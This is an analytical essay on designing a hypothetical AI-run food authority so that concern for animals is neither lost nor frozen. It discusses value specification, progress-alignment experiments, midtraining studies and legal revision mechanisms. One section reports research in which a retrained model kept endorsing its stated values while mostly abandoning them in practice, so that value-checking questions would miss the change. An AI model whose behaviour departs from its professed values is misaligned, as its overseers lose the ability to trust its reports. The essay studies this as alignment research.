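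Much depends on what counts as a significant cost. Suppose the food authority had to make any change that prevents severe suffering and costs less than 1 unit per citizen. Better lighting in barns might qualify, but the cage ban in the earlier example, at 10 units each, would not. If the extra cost of cage-free eggs then fell by 10% a year, the ban would qualify after about 22 years, since

$$10 \times 0.9^{22} \approx 0.98$$

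The rule would therefore require more as new technology made humane treatment cheaper, whereas a fixed list of required practices would have to be amended. But the rule would never require a change that stayed expensive, however badly the animals were suffering.

That is why critics might think the minimum makes indifference respectable. In their 2026 reply, summarised on Moret's *Research* page, Tse and his co-authors say that taking animals' interests seriously means going beyond the minimum as that becomes feasible and desirable. The designer should therefore draft the rule as a floor. A statute that said "the authority shall consider animals only where the cost is low" would use nearly the same words but forbid later improvements.

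### What animal advocates disagree about

Fixing more than a minimum set of values would mean settling questions that divide the people who care most about animals. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to*, an essay from mid-2026, imagines advocates waking up with the power to rearrange society almost any way they liked. They would soon argue about whether some farmed animals have lives worth living, how far to intervene in nature to reduce wild animals' suffering, and how many hours of mild pain are as bad as a minute of agony.

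The author gives confidence levels for several beliefs that someone might want an AI to hold:

| Belief | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Treat sentient beings with compassion | 99.9% |
| Treat animals as sentient, and use the best evidence on how much they can feel | 98% |
| Work to reduce suffering and increase happiness | 85% |
| Work to abolish the slaughter of sentient animals for food, clothing and research | 70% |
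| Capacity for welfare rises less than proportionally with the number of neurons | 55% |
| Hens in battery cages have lives that are good overall | 10% |

These are one person's judgements, but the pattern is useful. Confidence is highest for the broad principles and falls as the claims become more specific. It falls further if a designer fixes several at once. If the first four were independent, the chance that all of them are right would be

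$$0.999 \times 0.98 \times 0.85 \times 0.70 \approx 58\%$$

They are probably connected, so the true figure may be closer to 70%, but that is still a lot of doubt for something permanent.

The weights between species are even less certain. The essay cites estimates by Rethink Priorities, a research group, of different animals' capacity for pleasure and suffering. On a scale where a human is 1, the group's middle estimate is 0.515 for a pig and 0.031 for a shrimp. If the authority could spare either one pig or 100 shrimp from equally severe treatment, on these estimates it should choose the shrimp, whose combined weight is 3.1. But the 90% range for a shrimp runs from 0 to 1.149, and at 0 the authority should help the pig. An authority that permanently fixed the middle estimate could spend centuries protecting animals that feel nothing, or neglecting animals that feel more than a person does.

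Wild animals raise questions about what to value as well as how much. A reader commenting on the essay asks whether it would be right to alter animals' nervous systems so that they hardly suffered, and whether people should preserve screwworms, parasites whose larvae eat living flesh, just because they are a species. A rule requiring an AI to minimise suffering would settle both questions in ways that many people who love animals would hate.

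Anima International proposes looking for the smallest set of values that would make the future reliably good for animals. It suggests that one might be enough: compassion and fairness toward every being capable of suffering or autonomy. This proposal minimizes how much designers have to specify, while *AI Alignment* minimizes how much people have to give up. An AI that acted on universal compassion might close every farm in the country at enormous cost, which that paper's rule would never require.

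### Whether better reasoners would find better values

Leaving values open makes most sense if whoever decides later will know better. The essay asks whether any sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at the same moral truth. If so, fixing today's views could do enormous harm by holding a wiser system to the conclusions of a less wise one. If not, there is no reason to expect a more capable AI to have better values than ours, and the essay concludes that we should then hold AI to our own views in proportion to our confidence in them.

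Better reasoning would plausibly help animals. Intelligent people once believed, wrongly, that babies did not feel pain. People also defend the treatment of farm animals partly with factual claims, such as that hens don't mind cages or that fish feel nothing. They often treat similar animals, such as pigs and dogs, differently without being able to say why. A reasoner that knew more about animals and noticed its own inconsistencies would have fewer ways to justify excluding animals from moral concern.

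But many highly intelligent people who sincerely believe in fairness and compassion give animals almost no weight. The essay expresses more than 98% confidence that they are mistaken, and treats this as evidence that intelligence doesn't reliably correct the mistake. Current AI models show no clear link between capability and concern for animals either. Faunalytics reports that some small models scored among the best on ANIMA, a benchmark of this concern, while some highly capable ones scored poorly. This is weak evidence about the distant future, because developers trained all these models to be useful to customers rather than leaving them to work out ethics for themselves.

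Knowing the moral truth might not be enough to change behavior. A person can believe that cages are wrong and still buy eggs from caged hens. An AI built to serve citizens' preferences could likewise conclude that hens matter and keep serving those preferences.

It therefore helps to separate caring about animals from knowing about them. More capable systems will very likely know more about what a shrimp feels, but they may not care. That suggests fixing the instruction to take suffering seriously and leaving open which animals suffer and how much. The essay divides the questions similarly, although its author isn't sure where to draw the line. One reader replied that even an AI far better than people at predicting consequences should not choose the goals. The author accepted this distinction but expects people to get so used to deferring to AI that they will let it choose the goals too.

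The advice to fix values in proportion to our confidence also leaves out how likely later decision-makers are to get those values right. Suppose a designer is 85% sure that the authority should aim to reduce suffering and increase happiness. She should fix that aim only if later decision-makers, left free, would be less than 85% likely to get the matter right. If she expects them to be careful, compassionate and better informed, she might put their chances at 90% and leave the question open. If she expects an egg company to train the systems that decide, she might put the chances at 40% and fix the aim. When the two numbers are close, she should leave the question open, because a mistake by later decision-makers would be easier to correct than one she had made permanent.

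### Learning the direction of moral change

A designer could fix a method for updating values instead of choosing the values themselves. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed *progress alignment*, which means training AI to learn how human morality has changed and to keep up with or anticipate further change. They worried that ordinary training would freeze present moral blind spots, and they built a set of tests for methods that might avoid this.

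The tests need people from different periods, so the researchers used language models as substitutes. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They then trained all 18 models to follow instructions, using conversations chosen to avoid expressing moral preferences or reflecting a particular period.

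Researchers measured a model's values by asking it 5,104 questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and condensing the answers into a list of 19 numbers. They compared two models by the *cosine similarity* of their lists, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge.

Each test moves forward one century at a time. The AI under test puts questions or requests to the model that stands in for people of that century, learns from the replies and adjusts its own values. There are three tasks:

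- *Following.* The AI has to match the values of the current century. Its score is the sum of the similarities, with at most 1 point per century.
- *Predicting.* The AI still sees only past and present values, but it scores more for resembling later centuries. For every century $m$, the scoring finds the AI's best match among the models from century $m$ onwards, then adds up the results. An AI with 21st-century values does well for every $m$, while one with 15th-century values does well only up to the 15th.
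- *Co-evolving.* The AI's answers also train the human stand-in, so each influences the other. The score depends on whether the stand-in ends up closer to the values of later centuries. This is the task that imitates lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues compared an AI that copied current preferences with two that forecast future ones by extending past changes. For example, if 20% of people objected to a practice in one century and 30% in the next, a straight-line forecast would predict 40% in the century after. The first-order method forecast one century ahead, and the more elaborate second-order method forecast two. The researchers combined each with two kinds of training: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a scoring model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from people's choices without one. The table gives each method's best score.

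| Task and training | Copying the present | First-order forecast | Second-order forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following, RLHF | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Following, DPO | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Predicting, RLHF | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Predicting, DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Co-evolving, RLHF | 38.6 | Failed | Failed |
| Co-evolving, DPO | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Forecasting had no consistent advantage. With DPO, which usually gave the higher scores, the AI that just copied the present predicted the future slightly better than either forecaster. The second-order forecast did best on co-evolving, but only with DPO. The two failures happened because training left the models too damaged to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also found that their stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Nearly all the documents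 are in English.

A deeper problem is that someone has to decide which changes were progress. Qiu and colleagues' scoring rewards resemblance to later centuries, so it treats later values as better, although they call their approach strictly value-neutral because they don't say in advance which values are better. That assumption is dangerous for animals because, as McKay observed, wealthy societies industrialised farming while expressing more concern for animals. An AI might therefore forecast growing compassion if it learned from what people wrote, but more cages if it learned from what farms did. If a historian labelled each change as progress or decline, the AI would be learning the historian's values.

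The researchers acknowledge that forecasts based on past trends can amplify existing moral concepts but may not produce new ones, and suggest that AI might help with moral philosophy instead. The forecasts also have little data, because there is only one human history and nine centuries give just nine points for each trend.

Later research has addressed parts of this problem. Qiu co-wrote the 2025 study of how people and an AI can count the same evidence twice, and the 2026 Google DeepMind simulations also treat values as changing over time. Both help explain how an AI could hold people back, but neither shows that an AI can tell moral progress from other changes in values. The food authority could still use forecasts to raise questions. If its model predicted that people in fifty years would condemn the way farms kill fish, parliament could hold a hearing on the issue now. Letting the model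 change the rules on its own would be much harder to defend.

### Whether trained concern lasts

Every option that relies on training a model assumes that the model will keep the values developers give it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They used *midtraining*, an added stage in which a model reads documents after its general training but before it learns to be an assistant.

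Another AI wrote a few thousand documents that looked like institutional reports. They presented concern for animals as a trait of competent institutions that leads to better results, rather than telling the reader to care about animals. The template also claimed that Berkeley researchers had seen empathy for other kinds of beings emerge on its own in well-trained AI assistants. For comparison, a second copy of the model learned instead from questions and compassionate answers about animals. Both copies in this comparison had already had some training as assistants.

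At first, the model trained on the documents did much better on ANIMA, scoring 76.8% compared with 40.4% for the one trained on questions and answers. Both models then went through ordinary assistant training unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The comparison was uneven, because the first model learned from 5.12 million words and word fragments about compassion and the second from 0.19 million. The second model's score also rose from 40.4% to 51.7% after training unrelated to animals, so ANIMA may partly measure how well a model answers questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh developed the benchmark alongside the training and had not checked the AI judge's scores against those of human experts. Still, these limitations don't easily explain a fall from 76.8%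 to about 50%.

More encouragingly, a model trained on documents about animals also became more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and this lasted through some later training. The researchers found no significant change in power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, resistance to misuse or general ability. The effect was stronger when the documents linked compassion to being an AI assistant. In that experiment, ordinary training on example answers greatly reduced the effect, but reinforcement learning with an AI's feedback did not.

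Larger models can lose trained values too. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. They trained their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about an egalitarian charter for choosing crews. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the cheapest option later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter in such conflicts only 13% of the time.

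It also described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so someone who tested it only by asking about its values would have noticed almost no change.

The model also did not reliably apply rules it had read about but never practised. On two of the charter's seven clauses, a model that had read about them complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated text. Concern for animals would probably have to cover many unpractised cases, such as a species that nobody farms yet.

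Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, and they expect leading AI companies to have better methods. The results they review from those companies conflict. Anthropic researchers found that documents about a model's constitution improved its behaviour in new situations and that the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained models to reason.

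If values are this easy to overwrite, training alone would not lock in either concern for animals or indifference to them. The outcome would depend on who trained the model last and for what purpose. The food authority's suppliers will keep retraining its assistants to save money and please customers, and a few hundred purchasing records that favour the cheapest eggs might undo earlier training. The authority should therefore put any minimum concern for animals in its statute, where retraining can't erase it. After every update, it should check what the assistants buy when sparing an animal costs a little more.

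## Build in ways to revise the rules

Even a statute that requires a minimum concern for animals may need to change. Parliament might set the minimum too low or protect an animal that turns out to feel nothing, and it cannot foresee every animal that companies will want to farm. Revision provisions let people reopen such decisions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that elections and regulation can take years or decades to respond while technology keeps changing, so these provisions need deadlines.

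These provisions are probably easiest to get early, because an authority that already runs smoothly has little reason to invite challenges. *Preventing Animal Suffering Lock-in* distinguishes *steering* (influencing an institution while people are still designing it) from *adaptation* (trying to reform it later).

### Rules that expire

Most rules stay in force until someone changes them, so anyone who can block a vote can preserve them. The American committee chairman who would not schedule a hearing on laboratory animals kept the existing rules in place. Under a *sunset clause*, a rule ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. If the permission to experiment had been about to expire, the researchers would have needed that hearing more than the campaigners did.

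Legislators can make renewal a formality, though. In 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but it later made 14 of them permanent. Regular renewals also give every lobby a recurring chance to seek changes. The US farm bill comes up for renewal about every five years, and the pork industry used the latest renewal to try to override Proposition 12. A sunset clause is failing if renewals pass without a hearing, or as one paragraph of a much larger bill.

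It matters a great deal which rules expire. Suppose the permission to keep hens in cages lapses every eight years, and parliament has a 15% chance of refusing each renewal. The equivalent yearly chance of change is

$$1 - 0.85^{1/8} \approx 2\%$$

which is the rate that the invented country had before automation. But if a ban on cages had to pass the same test every eight years, its chance of surviving five renewals would be only $0.85^5$, or about 44%. The authority should therefore put expiry dates on permissions to confine animals and leave them off protections.

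Farmers would bear much of the cost. A farmer who spends 2 million units on a barn that lasts 20 years has to recover 100,000 a year before interest. If a lender feared the permission would end after eight years, the farmer might have to recover 250,000 a year. Eggs would cost more, and small farms would struggle to borrow. Parliament could reduce this risk by letting farmers keep using existing barns for some years after it refuses a renewal, but the hens in them would then stay caged longer.

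### Reviews that new evidence can start

New research on sentience can appear at any time, so the rules need reviews prompted by new evidence as well as scheduled ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for AI companies, similarly commits companies that sign it to reassess their safety procedures every 12 months, or sooner if they have good reason to think the procedures have become inadequate.

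New evidence has widened legal protection before. In 2021 a review for the British government, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, found strong evidence that octopuses and crabs are sentient. The government then added them to its bill on animal sentience, which became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Ministers can extend the law to other invertebrates without a new act of parliament.

Reviews often run late. The EU's 1999 directive on laying hens required a report on housing systems by the start of 2005, but the Commission did not publish it until January 2008. The directive banned barren cages from 2012 whether or not the report appeared, so the delay did not postpone the ban. If the ban had depended on the report, hens might have stayed in those cages for another three years.

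A review clause should therefore specify what happens when the reviewer misses the deadline. It should also let someone outside the authority start a review, since officials who like a rule will seldom find that new evidence casts doubt on it. This would help with the problem the Brambell committee faced in the 1960s, when ministers treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to leave farms alone. An auditor could spot failure by counting overdue reviews and rejected requests for review.

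### Zurich's animal lawyer

From 1992 to 2010, the Swiss canton of Zurich had a lawyer who represented animals in criminal cases. The cantonal government appointed the lawyer from animal protection groups' nominees. According to the government's statement *Motion (Abschaffung des kantonalen Tieranwaltes)* (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2010), the lawyer exercised the rights of an injured party and took instructions from nobody.

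Prosecutions became far more common. The last holder of the post, Antoine Goetschel, handled 150 to 200 cases a year, compared with 2 to 10 before the office existed, according to Tages-Anzeiger's *Im Tierschutz beginnt für den Kt ZH nun eine Probezeit* (2010). The office cost 80,000 francs a year, or about 6 centimes per resident. In its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2010*, the canton's veterinary office (Veterinäramt Zürich) partly credited the animal lawyer for the high number of proceedings.

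Cantons can get cases prosecuted without an animal lawyer, however. The Stiftung für das Tier im Recht, a Swiss animal law foundation, counted 712 cases nationwide in 2008, including 190 in Zurich. St Gallen had 141 with roughly a third of Zurich's population and no animal lawyer, while Geneva had 2 and Valais had 1. The differences probably reflect whether someone is responsible for pursuing cases more than how people treat animals.

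The effect on punishments was small. In *Unterlagen Pressekonferenz A.F. Goetschel*, Goetschel reported that fines averaged 520 francs in 25 of his early cases, compared with 458 francs nationally in 2006, and said he would not settle for so little in the long run.

The office also did more for pets than for farmed animals. Of the 176 proceedings that began in 2010, 102 concerned pets and 59 concerned farms. Dogs were the victims in 79 cases, pigs in 10, and poultry and other birds in 5, although the canton's slaughterhouses killed about 263,000 pigs that year. A lawyer who acts only in criminal cases can do little about suffering that the law allows.

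In March 2010 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give every canton an animal lawyer, by 70.5% nationally and 63.5% in Zurich. NZZ's *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt* (2010) recounts that Goetschel had warned the campaigners they might get his own office abolished. It closed that December. NZZ attributes the closure to the vote, but the cantonal government attributed it to a new federal code of criminal procedure, which was about to replace the 26 cantonal codes. The new code allowed public authorities, but not an independent lawyer, to act for animals in court. The government had even opposed a motion to delete the provision on the animal lawyer. The vote may still have discouraged politicians from looking for a way to keep the office independent.

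The veterinary office took over the lawyer's rights in court, including the right to see files, request evidence and appeal when prosecutors drop a case. It gave the work to a lawyer on a 40% part-time contract who reported to the cantonal vet, who reported to the health minister. A government spokesman accepted that the new post was less independent than the old one but expected no harm from this, according to Der Landbote's *Neues Regime unter Beobachtung* (2010). Such a body can fail this way without anyone noticing, because its formal powers stay the same, so an auditor would need to check who can give it orders.

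### The UK's Animal Sentience Committee

The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* created the Animal Sentience Committee, which chooses government policies to examine and reports on whether ministers properly considered the effects on animals. Ministers must answer each report in parliament within three months, not counting certain periods when parliament isn't sitting.

The committee's website lists ten reports and six government replies, but leaves out the government's reply to a report on glue traps. The duty to reply therefore seems to work, but ministers don't have to follow the advice. In February 2025 the committee made 16 recommendations on enforcing animal welfare law. The UK government's reply that June, *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2025), promised better data and audits of local authorities. It rejected a central enforcement body as costly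 and slow to set up, and also rejected a minimum level of resources. It did not adopt a minimum interval for reviewing the welfare codes, but said the government would consider updating them where necessary if it had the resources.

The committee has limited reach. None of its ten reports is about a particular way of housing farm animals. It also can't examine decisions by local authorities or non-departmental public bodies, according to UK-Vet Livestock's *The role of the Animal Sentience Committee*. The food authority might well count as a non-departmental public body, so a copy of the British committee could have no power over the institution that matters most. Some of the committee's advice also requires no reply. The chair noted that this was true of its opinion on how laws define animals (Meredith and Hawkins, 2026), because the opinion was not a formal report.

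The British committee gets ministers to explain themselves but can't take them to court, while Zurich's lawyer could contest individual cases but not the rules. An advocate for animals at the food authority would need both powers.

### Outside investigation

Undercover work and leaks need legal protection even when the practices they reveal are lawful. The European AI code is a useful precedent because it requires companies to give independent researchers access to their models for some kinds of safety testing, and forbids companies to retaliate against researchers who meet certain conditions. Companies normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 working days. A similar rule for farms would leave time to deal with privacy and disease risks before publication.

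The companies write the criteria for choosing the researchers, and a farm with that power could admit only its friends. The choice of farms is another problem. According to the British government's reply on enforcement, its inspectors used to choose some farms at random and others because they looked risky, but now they focus on the risky ones. That is a sensible way to find offenders with few inspectors, but it reveals little about how animals live on an ordinary farm. If outsiders report very different conditions from those the authority's own cameras record, either the outsiders are seeing unusual farms or the cameras' software is missing something.

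### What the EU code says about non-human welfare

The European AI code also mentions "non-human welfare", but in weaker terms than Brazilek and colleagues report. They offer their travel-booking test as a way to comply with the code, and write that the code lists harm to non-human welfare as a *systemic risk*, its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

Under the code, a company first lists the risks from its model that could be systemic. An appendix gives examples that companies "will draw upon" for this list, including non-human welfare, the environment, privacy and public mental health. The company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. The harm to hens when a model recommends cheap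 eggs might not qualify, because much older models can make the same recommendation.

If the company decides that the risk is systemic, it has to test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and define an acceptable level of risk. It may go ahead with the model only if the risk is acceptable. If it decides that the risk isn't systemic, it mainly has to describe how it reached its list of systemic risks in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Companies always have to treat four other risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported that an earlier draft had already put non-human welfare on the optional list.

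So the code requires companies to consider animals but not to protect them. It doesn't define non-human welfare, and a company may be able to comply with very little effort. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) simply includes the phrase in a list of examples much like the code's own. The public may learn little about a company's reasoning, because companies have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

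Signing the code is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that following it creates a presumption that a company complies with the AI Act, though under the code's own terms this is not conclusive evidence. The code had 29 signatories by February 2026, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office could use such a request to ask what a company did about non-human welfare. The phrase gives animal advocates a useful reason to raise the question every year, but the provision isn't working if companies keep giving the same one-sentence answer.

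### Provinces and citizens' assemblies

Letting provinces set stricter rules gives reformers a second way to change the law and shows the rest of the country what a reform costs. Zurich's animal lawyer was one such experiment. It ended when a national code standardised criminal procedure, for purposes much wider than animal protection. National law should therefore explicitly protect this provincial power, and an auditor should record each provincial rule that a national law cancels.

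Regional rules can be a nuisance for producers who have to meet several standards, and some problems need a national answer. The UK's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee views on animals as sentient beings* reports that the committee thought a UK-wide ban on selling glue traps would work better than separate rules, but the response covered only England.

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of people, chosen by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations. It can take up a question that politicians prefer to avoid. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, 150 citizens made proposals on climate policy in 2020, and the government dropped or weakened many of them. An assembly needs a guarantee that parliament will vote on its proposals. It also needs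 to choose its own witnesses, because an authority that picked all the experts could largely determine the result. An assembly might still decide against animals, as Swiss voters did.

### Purchases that assistants made

The authority needs to limit what it counts as evidence of people's preferences. Edelman and colleagues argue that a system that infers preferences from behaviour treats a manipulated choice as a genuine one. Some economists try to avoid this by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. The authority would apply the same idea by leaving automatic purchases out of its count.

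In the earlier example of 100 citizens, 60 accepted whichever eggs were the default. Excluding their purchases makes the caged share about 63% under either default, down from 85% when the default is caged and up from 25% when it is cage-free. The rule prevents whoever sets the default from influencing the count, which can help or harm the hens.

Edelman and colleagues add that someone has to decide which choices to exclude, and that this is a value judgement. An official who disliked the results could call unwelcome purchases "influenced" to exclude them. Publishing the count both with and without the excluded purchases would make this easier to detect. If the gap between the two counts widens over the years, the assistants' choices are having a growing effect on the official measure of what people want.

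### When repeal should be harder than adoption

Every provision so far could also help people remove protections for animals, and sometimes they would be right to do so. A review might conclude that fish feel less than scientists thought, or an assembly might vote to drop protections for hens to make eggs cheaper.

It is tempting to say that repeal should be harder because mistakes cost animals so much more than they cost people. But that argument proves less than it seems to. Let $q$ be the probability that animals need a protection, $H$ the yearly harm if they need it and don't have it, and $K$ the yearly cost if they have it and don't need it. The protection is worth having when $qH > (1-q)K$, or

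$$q > \frac{K}{H+K}$$

If the harm is three times the cost, the threshold is 25%. Parliament should then adopt the protection when $q$ is above 25% and repeal it when $q$ is below that. High stakes for animals justify acting on weak evidence, but the standard of evidence should be the same for adoption and repeal.

The better reasons concern politics and the cost of change. Producers can campaign every year to repeal a protection, and the hens it covers can't campaign to restore it. Farmers who have paid for new barns also lose out if a rival can suddenly return to cages. Suppose each new parliament has a 20% chance of having a majority for repeal. If one parliament can repeal the protection alone, the chance of repeal over five parliaments is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. If two parliaments in a row have to agree, it falls to about 13%.

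However, the same device would also protect mistaken rules. A rule that hens must go outdoors could spread avian flu among them, and waiting for an election to change it would make the outbreak worse. Opponents of reform can use the device too. Voters in North Dakota (2012) and Missouri (2014) added a right to farm to their state constitutions, which ordinary legislation can't remove. Making repeal harder therefore seems most justified for broad protections that rest on good evidence, such as the minimum concern for suffering, and is much harder to justify for a specific requirement such as a type of barn.

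### Clauses for the food authority

Parliament could add these eight clauses to the authority's statute. The numbers are starting points and would need adjusting with experience.

1. *Permission to confine a species in a particular way lapses after eight years unless parliament renews it, in a separate vote after a public hearing. Existing buildings may stay in use for up to 12 more years.* Eight years is two parliamentary terms. If there were 24 such permissions, parliament could consider three a year, which a small animal charity could keep up with. A barn that opened just after a renewal would have at least 20 years of use. Parliament could shorten the 12 years in severe cases by compensating farmers.
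2. *Every four years, the authority reviews which animals can suffer and what they need. It also starts a review within 60 days if an independent scientific panel or 20,000 citizens ask for one. While a review is overdue, it issues no new licences for the species concerned.* In a country of ten million, 20,000 people are 0.2% of the population, about the same share as a European citizens' initiative requires. It is also the number who wrote to parliament in the earlier example of shocking footage, so one serious exposé could be enough. AI assistants may not sign for their users, and a group can't repeat a request within two years without new evidence.
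3. *An animal advocate, independent of the authority, may see its files, appeal against its decisions and publish reports. The authority answers each report within three months, with reasons.* The deadline copies the British one, and the right to appeal comes from Zurich. Parliament would appoint the advocate for a single six-year term, from names put forward by animal groups and scientific societies, and the budget would be a fixed share of licence fees. The authority could then neither dismiss the advocate nor cut the money.
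4. *Each year an outside auditor picks 10% of farms at random for unannounced visits, and independent observers join the inspectors. Observers may publish what they record after 30 working days.* That means 400 farms, enough to estimate how common a practice is to within about 5 percentage points. If 40 of the 4,000 farms used a practice, the visits would miss all 40 only about 1.5% of the time. Each farm would get a visit about once in ten years, which should be tolerable for farmers.
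5. *Provinces may set stricter rules for animals kept or food sold there, if the rules treat all producers alike. Parliament may cancel such a rule only in a separate vote.* The separate vote prevents legislators from hiding the decision in a large bill.
6. *Every eight years, an assembly of 150 citizens considers whose interests the authority should count. Parliament votes on its proposals within 12 months.* This is the rule least likely to change by itself, so it gets its own process. With 150 people, a view that 5% of the country holds would almost certainly have at least one supporter in the room.
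7. *The authority does not count a purchase as a preference if an assistant made it without asking. It publishes its results with and without such purchases.* Asking once when the user sets up the assistant would not be enough. The user would have to confirm the choice at least every six months.
8. *Parliament may strengthen a protection for animals in one vote. Weakening one, or weakening these clauses, takes two votes with a general election between them. One vote is enough if the scientific panel finds that a protection harms the animals it covers.* Without the rule about the clauses themselves, opponents could remove the clauses first and the protections afterwards.

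Producers would reasonably object that this gives them at most eight years of certainty. Animal advocates might object that parliament could keep renewing permission for cages forever. The clauses don't guarantee either side the result it wants, and they would take up a lot of time. If hearings become so frequent that only paid lobbyists attend, parliament should hold fewer.

### What an outside auditor should track

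Because ten years without a change would reveal very little, an auditor should watch the steps that lead to change.

| Indicator each year | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Permissions renewed, amended and refused | Parliament renews all of them unamended for eight years, or without separate hearings |
| Reviews completed on time, and requests refused | A review is more than six months late, or officials refuse most requests |
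| The advocate's budget, appeals and replies received | The budget falls after inflation, or the authority answers on time but never changes anything |
| Problems found on random visits, compared with camera reports for the same farms | Visitors find problems on 12% of farms and the cameras on 3% |
| Days between a request for footage and its release | The wait grows, or refusals cluster around one species |
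| Staff disclosures, and what happened to those staff | Disclosures stop although random visits still find problems |
| Stricter provincial rules in force, and rules cancelled | Parliament cancels rules faster than provinces make them |
| The preference count with and without automatic purchases | The gap widens for three years in a row |
| The AI system's rulings on test cases, before and after strong new evidence of suffering | The evidence never changes a ruling |
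| Protections strengthened and weakened | Nearly all changes go in one direction, whatever the evidence |

An authority that knew these indicators could raise its scores on them without improving anything else, for example by granting many trivial reviews. The auditor should read a random sample of the decisions behind each number and have the power to add new indicators. The annual report should also give deaths, injuries and the number of animals on farms, because an authority could revise its rules every year and still leave the hens no better off.
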